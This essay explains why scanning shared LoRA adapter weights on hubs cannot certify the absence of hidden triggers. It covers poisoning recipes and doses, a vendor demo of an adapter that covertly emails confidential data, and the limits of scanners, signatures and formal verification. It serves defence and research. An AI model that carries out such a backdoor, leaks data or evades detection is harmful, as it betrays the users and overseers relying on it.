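# Why Inspecting Shared Model Weights Cannot Certify the Absence of Hidden Triggers

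## Shared adapters, hidden triggers and what hub scanners check

A language model is a computer program whose behavior depends almost entirely on a large collection of numbers called weights. Most people cannot afford to train one from scratch, so they start from a base model that a company or research group has published and adjust it for their own task. A popular method leaves the published weights unchanged and trains a small add-on file called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. Anyone who loads the adapter with the right base model gets the adjusted behavior.

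People share these files on hubs, public sites where anyone can upload and download models. Hugging Face is the best known. In *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, xcid and bquintero (2025) counted 2.2 million public model artifacts on Hugging Face. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) writes that public hubs host hundreds of thousands of community-uploaded LoRA adapters, which users often deploy after little more than a quick sanity check.

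That habit creates a risk, because a publisher can train an adapter to do its advertised job on ordinary inputs and something else when a secret pattern appears. Security researchers call this a backdoor. Hubs scan uploads and catch real attacks, but the scans that Hugging Face documents check for dangerous code, leaked passwords and known malware, and a backdoor of this sort is none of these. Anyone who wants to rule one out has two kinds of evidence, the numbers in the file and the model's outputs. It is far from obvious that either could ever support a certificate, meaning a justified claim that no input sets off hidden behavior.

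### What an adapter contains

Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. As the model processes text, it turns each fragment of the text (a token) into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another, with other operations in between. Write W for one of these matrices and x for the list that arrives at it. The base model computes Wx. With the adapter loaded, it computes

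Wx + ΔWx, where ΔW = BA.

LoRA saves space by storing the update ΔW as two factors, A and B, instead of storing it whole. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) gives their shapes. A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns, where d_in and d_out are the lengths of W's input and output lists. Whoever trains the adapter chooses r, called the rank, which is usually small.

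Take a matrix with 4096 rows and 4096 columns. It has 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, A holds 16 × 4096 = 65,536 numbers and B holds another 65,536, so the update needs 131,072 numbers in all. That is one 128th of the original, or about 0.8%. For any square matrix of width d the share is 2r/d, so doubling the rank doubles it, and a smaller model with narrower matrices pays proportionally more for the same rank. At two bytes per number, the full matrix would take up about 34 megabytes and its update about a quarter of a megabyte. An adapter normally carries a pair of factors for several matrices in each layer of the model. (Software usually multiplies BA by a fixed scaling constant as well, which changes none of the counting.)

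Although A and B together hold only 0.8% as many numbers as W, their product BA is a full 4096 by 4096 matrix that can change every entry of W. The low rank limits how varied that change can be. A reduces the 4096 numbers in x to 16, each measuring how strongly x points in one particular direction. B turns those 16 numbers back into 4096, and each of the 16 controls the strength of one fixed pattern of change in the output. If x has no component along any of the 16 directions, the adapter doesn't change the output.

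So an adapter's small file size is, on its own, only weak evidence that it has no hidden trigger. An update that stays near zero on ordinary inputs and grows large on one unusual pattern doesn't need many parameters. If the base model already represents that pattern along a separate direction, one of the 16 slots could in principle be enough at that layer.

### Triggers, payloads and backdoors

Suppose a software company receives thousands of support tickets a day and wants a model to sort them into technical faults, billing questions, refund requests that need review, and refunds that a manager has already approved. An engineer finds an adapter for this task on a hub, with a clear description and good test scores. The publisher has not disclosed that it trained the adapter to file any ticket containing the phrase "as agreed at Lindow Quay" under approved refunds, which the company pays without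 further review.

The phrase is the trigger, and the misfiling is the payload, which is what the model does when the trigger is present. Together they form the backdoor. The publisher can use it by becoming a customer and submitting a support ticket that contains the phrase, without breaking into anything.

The engineer runs the adapter on 2,000 old tickets and compares the results with how the staff filed them. The adapter gets 95% right. No old ticket contains the phrase, so the backdoor never fires, and an adapter without it would get the same score. Testing on 10,000 more old tickets would not reveal the backdoor either.

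Building such an adapter takes modest effort. The publisher copies some refund requests from the training data, inserts the phrase, changes their label to "approved", and mixes the altered copies with the original examples. Lelle tested the same method on a security tool, an adapter that labels incoming prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are texts meant to smuggle instructions into an AI system. The base model was Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, and the clean training set had 546 examples. For the poisoned versions, Lelle took injection examples, put "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of them, and labeled them harmless.

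The adapter classified 95.7% of 116 test prompts correctly whether it was trained with no poisoned examples or with 25. The two versions differed only when Lelle put the trigger in front of the test set's injection prompts. The clean adapter then failed to flag 1.7% of them, and the poisoned one failed to flag any. Ten poisoned examples produced no measurable backdoor in that first sweep. In a finer sweep with three training runs at each setting, the backdoor's average success rate rose from 31% at 15 poisoned examples to 94% at 24.

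Lelle also varied the adapters' rank. With 25 poisoned examples, adapters of rank 16 and rank 32 both reached 100% success, while adapters of rank 8 averaged 53%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed between 95% and 97% throughout. The lower rank weakened the attack at this dose, but a user could not have identified the backdoored adapters from ordinary test scores. These are small models doing a task with a one-word answer, and the number of poisoned examples needed would differ elsewhere. When Lelle repeated the experiment on a larger Qwen model with 7 billion weights, five poisoned examples gave 58% success, while the same number had given none on the model with 1.5 billion.

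A trigger can be a rare token, an ordinary phrase or a subject. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use the example of an adapter that outputs "HACKED" whenever the rare token "cf" appears. They also trained adapters with the trigger phrase "Important update:", which could appear in anyone's mail. When the trigger is a subject, the victim supplies it during normal work, and the attacker never has to send anything.

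In Lelle's threat model, the publisher chooses every training example and training option, can test the finished adapter on any input before release, and writes its public description. The publisher cannot alter the base model, because anyone can check a copy against the public original. The downloader has all the weights of the adapter and the base model, knows the claimed task, and can run the model on any text. The downloader lacks the training data, the trigger, and reliable knowledge of who the publisher is. A hub is in roughly the same position as the downloader but has many more adapters to check.

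### What the file can do when someone opens it

Hubs began scanning model files to catch code that could harm the computer loading them, not to check how the models behave. For years PyTorch, the most common software for building these models, saved weights by default in Python's pickle format. A pickle is a list of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the saved object. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the dangerous instructions are the ones that import a function and the one that calls it with arguments the file supplies. *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates the risk by saving a harmless sentence as a pickle and inserting one extra instruction. When the file is loaded, the computer prints a taunting message and then returns the sentence as usual. An attacker could use the same method to install malicious software.

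The Hub's pickle scan reads a file's instructions without running them, lists every import on the file's page, and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face describes its lists of safe and unsafe imports as a best effort and tells users that checking is their own responsibility. Two outside companies, JFrog and Protect AI, also provide scanners. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog, the company's scanner finds code inside model files and analyzes it for harmful uses, since such code is sometimes innocent. The page describes the scanner as detecting malicious behavior in machine learning models, but this refers to the behavior of code in the file, not to what the model writes. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, looks for pickle exploits and similar exploits in Keras, another model format, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI.

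All of this answers one question: could opening the file run somebody else's program on the user's machine?

The safetensors format settles that question more cleanly. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes a file with a simple header followed by raw numerical data, with no place for executable content, so loading it cannot run arbitrary code. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the library in March 2023 and found no critical flaw that led to code execution, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. The reviewers did find that missing checks allowed polyglot files, which pass as two formats at once, and the developers fixed this. EleutherAI, a research group that helped commission the audit, concedes in the same post that nobody can prove that such a library has no flaws. The engineering case is still strong, and Linux Foundation's *PyTorch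 Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* lists the format among the most widely used for distributing models.

Converting the ticket classifier from pickle to safetensors removes the risk of code execution, but the backdoor remains. It is stored in the values of A and B rather than in code, and safetensors preserves those values exactly.

Suppose an honest publisher trains a ticket classifier on the same base model, with the same rank and the same choice of matrices. The two files will contain tables with the same names and shapes, and they will be the same size apart from any free-text notes in the header. Otherwise, only the numbers in the tables will differ. No individual number is suspicious in the way that an instruction to import a command shell is. Any sign of trouble must lie in how the numbers relate to one another or in what they do to the base model. Puertolas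 Merenciano and colleagues look for the first kind of sign by computing statistics on the weights, which has worked in some cases and failed in others. The format check does not examine these relationships.

### Known malware, leaked passwords and file hashes

Hugging Face also runs every file through an antivirus program at each commit, or uploaded change. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* identifies the program as ClamAV, an open-source scanner. Cisco has since announced that its AI team will provide scanning for every public file on the Hub with an updated version of ClamAV. Each file gets a badge marking it as fine or infected, and a repository with an infected file displays a warning.

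Antivirus scanning checks whether a file contains anything resembling known malicious software. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) documents a repository that imitated an OpenAI release, passed 200,000 downloads, and carried a script that fetched data-stealing software onto Windows machines. An adapter whose only fault is that it misfiles certain tickets contains no script and resembles no malware, so a clean badge on it is accurate but does not rule out the fault.

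The scan for secrets protects the uploader rather than the downloader. Programmers sometimes leave working passwords or access keys in files they publish. Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning* explains that the Hub runs a tool called TruffleHog on every upload, tries any credentials it finds against the service they belong to, and emails the owner about the ones that work. The scan doesn't look for backdoors, so a publisher can easily pass it with a backdoored model.

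Since October 2025 the Hub has also looked up file hashes in VirusTotal's database and shown the result beside the file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Changing one byte changes the hash, so two files with matching hashes are, for practical purposes, the same file. The Hub sends VirusTotal none of the contents, and a verdict appears only if VirusTotal has analyzed that exact file before. The announcement by xcid and bquintero explains this mechanism but also describes the Hub's repositories as continuously scanned with VirusTotal, which overstates the check.

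A new adapter has a hash that nobody has seen. Even if VirusTotal listed the ticket classifier as malicious, its publisher could train it again from a different random starting point, or change one weight in the last decimal place, and upload a file whose hash has no record. VirusTotal (2025) names hidden backdoors among the risks of the AI supply chain, but the tools it describes in the same announcement explain what code does and look for unsafe patterns in file formats.

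Hashes are more useful for confirming that a file is the one somebody meant to use. A company that has examined an adapter can record its hash and refuse to load any file that doesn't match. This ensures that the company loads the file it examined, but not that the examination was reliable.

### What a publisher's signature proves

A hash does not identify who published a file. To link the hash to themselves, publishers use a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check.

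Hugging Face supports signed commits because git, the version-control system underneath the Hub, does not authenticate the author named on a commit. As Hugging Face explains in *Signing commits with GPG*, git controls who may upload to a repository, but anyone can put Elon Musk's name and address on their own work. If a publisher signs commits with a key and registers its public half with the Hub, the commits get a "Verified" badge, which means that the signature matches a key on that account. According to *Pickle Scanning*, signing shows where a file came from but does not guarantee that it is safe. Hugging Face advises there that a user who knows and trusts the signer can pretty safely trust the file, which relies entirely on the user's opinion of the signer.

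Newer schemes sign whole models. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry project under the standards body OASIS, describes the procedure. The publisher's software computes a hash for each file in the model, lists the hashes in a standard form and signs the list. The downloader's software checks the signature, recomputes the hashes from the files on disk and compares them with the list. If they all match, nobody, including the hub, has altered the files since the publisher signed them. The coalition recommends that hubs also verify signatures on upload. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, maintains a software library for signing and verifying models of any format and size.

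A publisher can sign more than a list of hashes. The coalition distinguishes claims about integrity (this model has this hash), provenance (this model came out of this process with these inputs), and properties (this model scored so much on this test). A publisher could sign the property claim "this adapter has no backdoor", but the signature would prove only that a particular party made the claim, not that the claim is true. In the coalition's scheme, consumers first decide whose claims to believe, then withdraw that trust from anyone who turns out to have signed a false one. The coalition also states that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

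The ticket classifier's publisher signs it with a real key on a real account. Every check correctly succeeds because the file, including its backdoor, is what the publisher meant to release. Removing the backdoor would now invalidate the signature. An honest publisher can also sign a backdoored model in good faith after training it on a dataset that somebody else has poisoned.

Signatures stop a compromised hub from swapping files and a stranger from passing off work as OpenAI's. They also give investigators a name to start from when something goes wrong. If the publisher is malicious, signatures offer only accountability after the fact, whether the publisher has built up a decent reputation or is an unknown whom people download from anyway.

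### Whether any hub runs the adapter

Hugging Face's documentation describes no behavioral test, which would involve running the base model with the adapter on chosen inputs and examining the outputs. In July 2026, the security section in the menu of Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page listed the malware, pickle and secrets scans and the scanners from Protect AI and JFrog, along with pages on access control and signing. All of those scanners examine files, as does the VirusTotal lookup.

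In the security notes for the hub it runs with Dell, Hugging Face defines model security as covering both a model's files and its potential malicious functional behavior. The same passage names malware and pickle scans as the means of assessing it, but neither scan tests how a model answers.

This is good evidence about what Hugging Face publicly offered by mid-2026, weaker evidence about what it may do privately, and no evidence about other hubs. The claim that no large hub tested adapters for behavior by late 2026 is therefore plausible but unproven. The reasons Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues give for the absence of such tests would apply to any hub. Checking the training data requires data that hubs rarely have. Running each adapter on test inputs is, in their view, too slow for a site with thousands of them, and it does little good when nobody knows the trigger. Speed may become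 less of a problem as computing gets cheaper, but the unknown trigger will remain one.

### A vendor's demonstration

In September 2026 the software company Red Hat published a demonstration that combines these elements, reproducing earlier research by originsec. It is best taken as an illustration, because the experiment is tiny and Red Hat sells the products that its article recommends. The base model had half a billion weights, and the adapter was a 35-megabyte safetensors file, trained on a few hundred examples in about six minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The adapter was disguised as a helper for pharmaceutical researchers, with the ability to send email.

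On routine requests, the assistant sent email only to the colleagues that users named. When a user pasted in confidential-looking drug data, it quietly sent the data to an outside address and then gave an ordinary reply. (The email tool was a stand-in that wrote to a local file, and the data were invented.) Red Hat reports results for four prompts. The assistant leaked data on the two confidential prompts but not on the two routine ones, and the base model without the adapter leaked nothing on any of them. These results show that the leak can happen, but four prompts are far too few to estimate how reliably it does.

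The trigger was a topic, so there was no secret phrase to search for, and the victims would have activated the payload by doing their jobs. Watching for odd emails from the assistant wouldn't have worked either, because the training data included plenty of legitimate emails.

Hugging Face scans every file on its Hub for malware and lets publishers sign their commits, contrary to the Red Hat article's claim that nobody virus-scans or signs safetensors files. But these measures would have done little to protect the pharmaceutical company, because a malware scan would have found only numbers in the adapter, and the adapter's author could have signed it.

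Red Hat recommends that companies test an adapter on adversarial prompts before putting it into production, including some with confidential-looking content. That would probably have caught this backdoor, since a drug company can guess that a thief would want drug data. The engineer with the support tickets has no similar hint about what to test, and no reason to type "Lindow Quay".

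## What it would mean to certify that an adapter has no trigger

The engineer would have no need to guess at phrases like "Lindow Quay" if somebody could prove that no ticket whatever makes the classifier misfile a refund. Researchers who verify neural networks have a standard form for such claims. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write it as

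for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

Here f is the function the network computes, X is the set of permitted inputs, and ψ (psi) is a property the output must have. For an adapter, f is the base model with the adapter loaded, and ψ is "this output is not the payload". A certificate must show that ψ holds for every x in X, whereas a test checks a single x. An x for which ψ fails is a counterexample, and the publisher of an adapter with a trigger already knows one, namely any ticket containing the trigger phrase.

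### Filling in the claim

The function f covers the whole computation: the base model's weights, the adapter and its scaling constant, the instructions that the company's software wraps around each ticket, and the precision at which the hardware stores numbers. If the company changes any of these, it has a different function and needs a new certificate. X, the set of permitted inputs, is easier to define, because the software can make it finite by rejecting tickets longer than, say, 2,000 tokens. The software can also strip out odd characters, as long as it does so in daily use as well as during the check.

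Most of the difficulty is in stating the property ψ. It can't be "the label is never 'approved refund'", because some tickets should get that label. The company wants something closer to "the label is 'approved refund' only if a manager approved the refund". Checking that for every possible ticket would require a rule that gives the right label for each one, and a company with such a rule would hardly need a classifier. A narrower property is easier to state, such as that no ticket gets the label unless it contains an approval number in a set format. A certificate for that property would stop a fraudster who has only the phrase, but not one who also invents a plausible number.

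The certificate also covers only the payload that ψ describes. A proof about refunds would not rule out the same adapter sending every complaint about one sales region to the wrong queue. Ruling out every payload would require a full description of correct behavior, so any certificate that someone could actually write would show only that no permitted input produces one particular payload.

When the output is free text, it can be unclear whether an answer counts as the payload, even when the payload has been named. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, trained a coding adapter to answer questions about Joe Biden negatively, and had another model rate how positive the answers were from 0 to 100. The backdoored adapter's answers averaged about 30, and a clean adapter's about 73. Despite this gap, a single lukewarm answer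 could have come from either adapter. Here ψ would have to set a threshold on some score, and the scoring model's mistakes could make the certificate wrong.

### What random tests can establish

Testing supports a weaker claim, about how often the payload appears on ordinary inputs. Suppose the engineer draws N tickets at random from the company's real traffic and the adapter wrongly approves none of them. If the true rate of wrong approvals were p, the chance of N clean results in a row would be (1 − p)^N. Set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

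(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, which gives p ≈ 3/N. Any higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such test runs, so the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. One failure among the N tests raises the bound to about 4.7/N.

With 2,000 tickets, the bound is 0.15%. At 3,000 tickets a day, that still allows up to four or five wrong approvals daily. To lower the bound to one in a million, the engineer would need three million tickets, each with a known correct label.

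The arithmetic depends on the tests being independent random draws from the traffic the adapter will face, and a fraudster's ticket isn't such a draw. If honest customers never write the trigger phrase, the backdoor causes no failures on their tickets, and the bound stays correct for those tickets however large N gets.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that spot-checks a loan classifier from an untrusted supplier. The supplier can still sell customers a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the classifier approves the loan.

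The bound is more useful against ordinary mistakes and against triggers that honest users supply. If one real request in a hundred contained confidential drug data, 300 random requests would probably have included at least one that set off the email leak in Red Hat's demonstration, though the testers would still have had to notice the email.

### What a detector's error rate covers

Detectors are usually judged by the share of backdoored adapters they miss and the share of harmless ones they flag (the false positive rate). Both are averages over the adapters built or gathered for the evaluation. If a detector missed 5% of the backdoored adapters in its test collection, it will probably miss about 5% of other backdoored adapters made in the same way. That rate does not predict how it will perform against an adaptive attacker, who knows how the detector works and can keep training until an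 adapter passes.

Even against attackers who make no such effort, the chance that an adapter which passes is backdoored depends on both the miss rate and how common backdoored adapters are on the hub, which nobody knows. A 5% miss rate therefore doesn't mean a 5% chance of a backdoor. A proof that an adapter has no trigger would stay true even if every other adapter on the hub were malicious.

Verifiers also make different errors from detectors. Vorobyov and Ilyushin call a verification method sound if it never returns "verified" for a property that does not hold. Many sound methods are incomplete, meaning that they sometimes return "unknown" for a property that does hold. A company using a sound verifier would reject some good adapters, but it would install a bad one only if the verifier had a bug or the company had specified the wrong property. With a detector, it runs some risk of installing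 a bad one each time.

### Conditional behavior that publishers put there on purpose

So far a backdoor has meant a trigger together with a payload. Several things that few people would call backdoors have both.

Publishers of adapters for image generators often teach the model a made-up word for a character or a drawing style, and print the word on the download page. The model draws the character or style when the prompt contains the word, and otherwise draws as it did before. *When LoRA Betrays* describes an attack with the same structure. The attackers freeze the base model, train an adapter on a few pairs of a trigger word and a target image, and get the target image 99.8% of the time when the word appears. Otherwise the model is indistinguishable from one with a clean adapter. The difference between the two adapters is that users of the first know the word and want the picture.

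Whether a trigger is disclosed doesn't always show whether it is harmful. For example, a company might train its adapter to answer one nonsense question with one nonsense sentence so that it can later recognize stolen copies. The company can't publish the question behind this ownership fingerprint, because a thief who knew it could train the answer away. The adapter therefore has a harmless trigger that only its publisher knows.

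Or suppose a publisher sells access codes, and the adapter performs best when the prompt contains a code and is mediocre otherwise. The payload is the good behavior, which most downloaders never see. The phrase "as agreed at Lindow Quay" could also be called an access code, since it gets whoever uses it a refund at the company's expense.

Formal definitions treat this differently. Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor by comparison with an honest training procedure. The dishonest procedure returns a classifier and a secret key, and anyone who holds the key can flip the classifier's answer by slightly changing an input. By that standard, the company with the fingerprint comes close to planting a backdoor, since it too departed from plain training to keep a secret input. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, call an image classifier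 clean if it does its intended task and has no attacker-planted trigger that induces targeted behavior. They describe this condition as purely behavioral, so classifiers that agree on every input are equally clean.

It is hard to make that condition purely behavioral, because "intended" and "attacker-planted" depend on who added a behavior and why. If two download pages offer the same file, but only one discloses that the adapter contains a fingerprint and that the hub holds a copy of the question, the two adapters give identical outputs on every input. A user still has reason to complain about the one without the disclosure.

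No proof about f can capture that difference, so the people who want the certificate have to write it into ψ by naming the outputs they refuse to accept and listing the exceptions they have agreed to. These exceptions don't have to be public. A publisher could give the hub a fingerprint, and the hub could check that its answer is harmless and leave that one question out of X. Defining ψ by outputs also removes much of the argument over motives. If the certificate establishes that no permitted ticket without an approval number receives a refund, the company doesn't need to know why the publisher might have wanted such a refund.

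### Nothing clean to compare with

A plain copy of a published model can be checked without writing down correct behavior, by comparing it with an original known to be good, which it should match exactly. This doesn't work for an adapter, because an adapter is meant to change the model's behavior.

*LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much an ordinary adapter can change a model's answers. A Llama model with 8 billion weights averaged 70.4% on eight sets of commonsense questions, and an ordinary adapter for those tasks raised the average to 87.5%. To raise the score by 17 points, the adapter must have changed at least 17% of the answers. A check that required agreement with the base model would therefore flag every adapter that works as intended.

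If the engineer instead trained a trustworthy ticket classifier and compared the adapter with it, a person would have to judge every disagreement, because even two trustworthy classifiers would disagree on some tickets if they were trained on different archives of old tickets or from different random starting points. And an engineer with the data and time to train a trustworthy adapter could simply use that one.

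Another possible baseline is a population of clean adapters, and detectors that read weights need something like it. But the adapters on hubs vary widely. Among the 796 LoRA adapters that Liu and colleagues found on Hugging Face in May 2025 for one Llama model, 558 changed all five of the groups of matrices they tracked, and 138 changed only two. The tasks ranged from coding to role-playing. A clean adapter can look unusual just because few others share its task, and nobody has confirmed that the others are clean.

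Even full-size models lack a natural reference, because, as Choudhary and colleagues observe, nobody can write down the distribution that clean pretrained weights come from. For their proofs, they construct a reference by adding carefully scaled random noise to the weights of a classifier from a trustworthy source. They show that if the classifier decides its cases by a wide enough margin, every noisy copy gives the same answers, so the copies can serve as a clean reference. This requires a trustworthy classifier to start with, which someone downloading a stranger's adapter does not have.

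Adapters from honest publishers also fail the strict claim. A classifier that gets 95% of tickets right gets 5% wrong, and some of those errors may be wrongly approved refunds. Even Lelle's clean adapter made some mistakes on injections that carried the trigger phrase. Classifiers also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered slightly to make the classifier give the wrong answer. Goldwasser and colleagues describe these as widespread in classifiers that nobody has tampered with. A search for counterexamples would therefore probably succeed even against an honest publisher's ticket classifier, and finding one would not show that the publisher planted it.

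A certificate, if anyone could get one, would rule out accidental triggers as well as planted ones, which is more than the engineer needs. But adapters from honest publishers also have accidental triggers, so most could never be certified for a payload as broad as "a wrongly approved refund". Certification might be possible only where the property is narrow and the publisher has trained the adapter to satisfy it.

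### Rice's theorem

Writers on software security sometimes offer a quick proof, based on Rice's theorem, that no scanner could ever certify a model. Under the theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs or no programs have that property. Containing a hidden trigger looks like a property the theorem covers.

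Rice's theorem covers arbitrary programs, including those that run forever on some inputs, and its proof relies on the fact that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. A language model with fixed weights is simpler because it performs a fixed number of arithmetic operations for each token it produces. Once the company limits the length of the input and the output, there are only finitely many inputs, and computing the result for each takes a known amount of time. A checker could run through all of them, and it would always finish and correctly report either a counterexample or a proof that there are none.

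Randomness in the output doesn't change this. A model that writes varied text computes a probability for every possible next token and then draws one, and the checker can read those probabilities directly.

Rice's theorem becomes relevant when someone places a model inside software that lets it write and run programs of any length with unlimited memory, because that combination is a general-purpose computer. The ticket classifier emits one label and stops, so the theorem is no obstacle to certifying it, but the length of the list is.

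### The cost of checking everything

Language models have vocabularies of roughly 150,000 tokens. (Some have fewer and some have more.) The number of possible inputs is 150,000 multiplied by itself once for each token of length:

| Length of input | Number of possible strings | Time at a billion strings per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 150,000 | under a millisecond |
| 3 tokens | 3.4 × 10^15 | 39 days |
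| 4 tokens | 5.1 × 10^20 | 16,000 years |
| 5 tokens | 7.6 × 10^25 | 2.4 billion years |

A billion strings per second is a very optimistic speed for a model with billions of weights, and five tokens is only a few words. A 100-token support ticket is one of about 10^518 possible strings of that length.

The 150,000 inputs in the table's top row take little compute to run, so an engineer could insert each single token at a fixed position in one ticket and look at every result. That would be a real certificate, but only for a very small X, consisting of that ticket with one token added at that position. A publisher could evade it by using a six-token trigger phrase.

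No general shortcut is known for avoiding the list by reasoning from the weights, either. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks built from the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a common component that outputs max(0, x), so positive numbers pass through unchanged and negative numbers become zero. They asked whether any input within given limits produces an output within given limits, where the limits are linear constraints such as "between 0 and 1", and proved that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to such a problem, but nobody has a method that always finds one quickly. Such a method would also quickly solve thousands of other hard problems.

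The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, known as 3-SAT, is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause comes out true. Write true as 1 and false as 0, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c. One ReLU handles each clause by computing

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

If at least one of the three parts is 1, the sum in the inner brackets is at least 1, the maximum is 0, and y is 1. If all three parts are 0, the maximum is 1 and y is 0. The network then adds up the y values. With n clauses, the total reaches n only if every clause is true. So the question "can this network ever output n?" has the same answer as the question "does this puzzle have a solution?". (A few extra units deal with inputs that lie between 0 and 1.)

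In an adapter, the trigger corresponds to the solution of the puzzle, and the payload corresponds to the output n. You can prove that a trigger exists by supplying it, and anyone can check it by running the network once. There is no known way, in general, to give a comparably short proof that an adapter has no trigger, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists.

NP-completeness describes the worst case across a whole family of networks, so it doesn't determine how long any particular network takes to check. Katz and colleagues stress that their own algorithm often did far better than the worst case because it could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search. The theorem also doesn't settle whether rank-16 changes to one fixed base model are as hard to check as networks in general. Real problems tend to be easier than the worst case, but that is less reassuring here because a malicious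 publisher wants the weights to be hard to check, whereas engineers who build an aircraft controller can design it to be verified. Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some kinds of network a malicious publisher can choose weights that defeat every efficient test.

### What verifiers can handle

Verification software checks whole regions of inputs at once. Given an interval for each input coordinate, it computes an interval for each neuron in the next layer that is certain to contain the neuron's true value. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the output. If the final interval excludes the payload, the property holds for every input in the region.

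The intervals tend to be too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example in which x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes z = y₁ + y₂. Since x₂ cancels out, z equals 2x₁ and lies between −2 and 2. A verifier that passes only intervals forward computes an interval of −2 to 2 for both y₁ and y₂. It doesn't track that they depend on the same inputs, so its interval for z is −4 to 4. If the payload needed z to exceed 3, the verifier would return "unknown" for a safe network.

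Better methods keep track of such dependencies but use more memory. To get a definite answer, they also split the problem into cases, such as a ReLU's positive and zero ranges, and recompute the bounds for each. With n ReLUs there can be up to 2^n cases. For 300 ReLUs that is about 2 × 10^90, so the main difficulty is discarding nearly all of them early.

Katz and colleagues did this for 45 networks of that size, each with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype system that advises drones on avoiding collisions. They proved, for example, that the system always reports a clear path when the other aircraft is far enough away. These proofs are certificates in the full sense because they cover every input in a region that matters, but the networks take only five numbers as input.

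*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on the field's annual contest, shows that the field had grown a great deal by 2026. The largest network in the contest was an image classifier with 138 million weights, but the tools had to check whether small changes to the pixels of particular images could alter the label. The transformers, which belong to the same broad family as language models, had two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier. The tools again had to check whether tiny changes to particular images could alter the label, with a limit of 100 seconds per image.

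A certificate against hidden triggers would have to cover the entire input space. A few of the contest's problems did this, and they were safety checks for control systems with two to six input variables.

For language, the contest offered a problem set called safeNLP, which has two networks. One classifies whether the user is asking if the chatbot is human, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a small classifier with 128 hidden units then reads. The verifier has to prove that this classifier gives the right label to every point in a box around a group of similar sentences. The proof does not cover the language model, but the ticket classifier's backdoor is in its language model.

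Speed is a problem even at this scale. Kaulen, who contributed one of the problem sets, ran the contest's winning tool on 60,000 robustness questions about image classifiers that had been trained to be verifiable. The tool could not settle 2,994 of them within 1,000 seconds each. Memory is also a limit because, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the standard tools need a network's weights and the tables computed from them, which are often larger, to fit on a single graphics processor. Splitting the weights across two processors cut peak memory use by 34 to 39% on the networks where they measured it, but showed that a different set of tables was the real bottleneck.

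A certificate may also fail to hold on real hardware, because verifiers mostly assume exact arithmetic and hardware rounds. Ladner and colleagues describe how a counterexample very close to the boundary can appear or vanish depending on the software version and the order of the arithmetic. The organizers therefore fixed one reference version for the contest. A company that ran a certified adapter at lower precision to save money would have no such reference. Verifiers can also have bugs, so the contest includes problems with known answers to catch them.

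None of this makes certification of language models impossible in principle, but current verifiers are far from achieving it. A base model with an adapter has billions of weights and dozens of layers, and there are 10^518 possible inputs of just 100 tokens. No verifier in the contest attempted a problem close to this scale.

### Adapters in combination

Suppose that someone closed this gap and certified the ticket classifier. The certificate would cover the classifier on one base model, with nothing else loaded. Users often load several adapters together, to combine, say, a skill with a writing style. The updates then simply add up, so that a matrix computes

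Wx + ΔW₁x + ΔW₂x.

The network's behavior does not add up in the same way, because each layer passes its sums through a nonlinear function. For example, a neuron might receive a number s and output ReLU(s − 1.5). Suppose that on some input the base model contributes 0 to s and each adapter adds 1. With either adapter alone, s is 1 and the neuron outputs max(0, 1 − 1.5) = 0. With both loaded, s is 2 and the neuron outputs 0.5. If a nonzero output from this neuron sets off a payload, each adapter could hold a valid certificate even though the pair has a backdoor.

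The base model matters for the same reason. If another version had a threshold of 0.9 instead of 1.5, a single adapter would produce an output of 0.1. People do load adapters on models closely related to the original base model, and a certificate for the original does not carry over to them.

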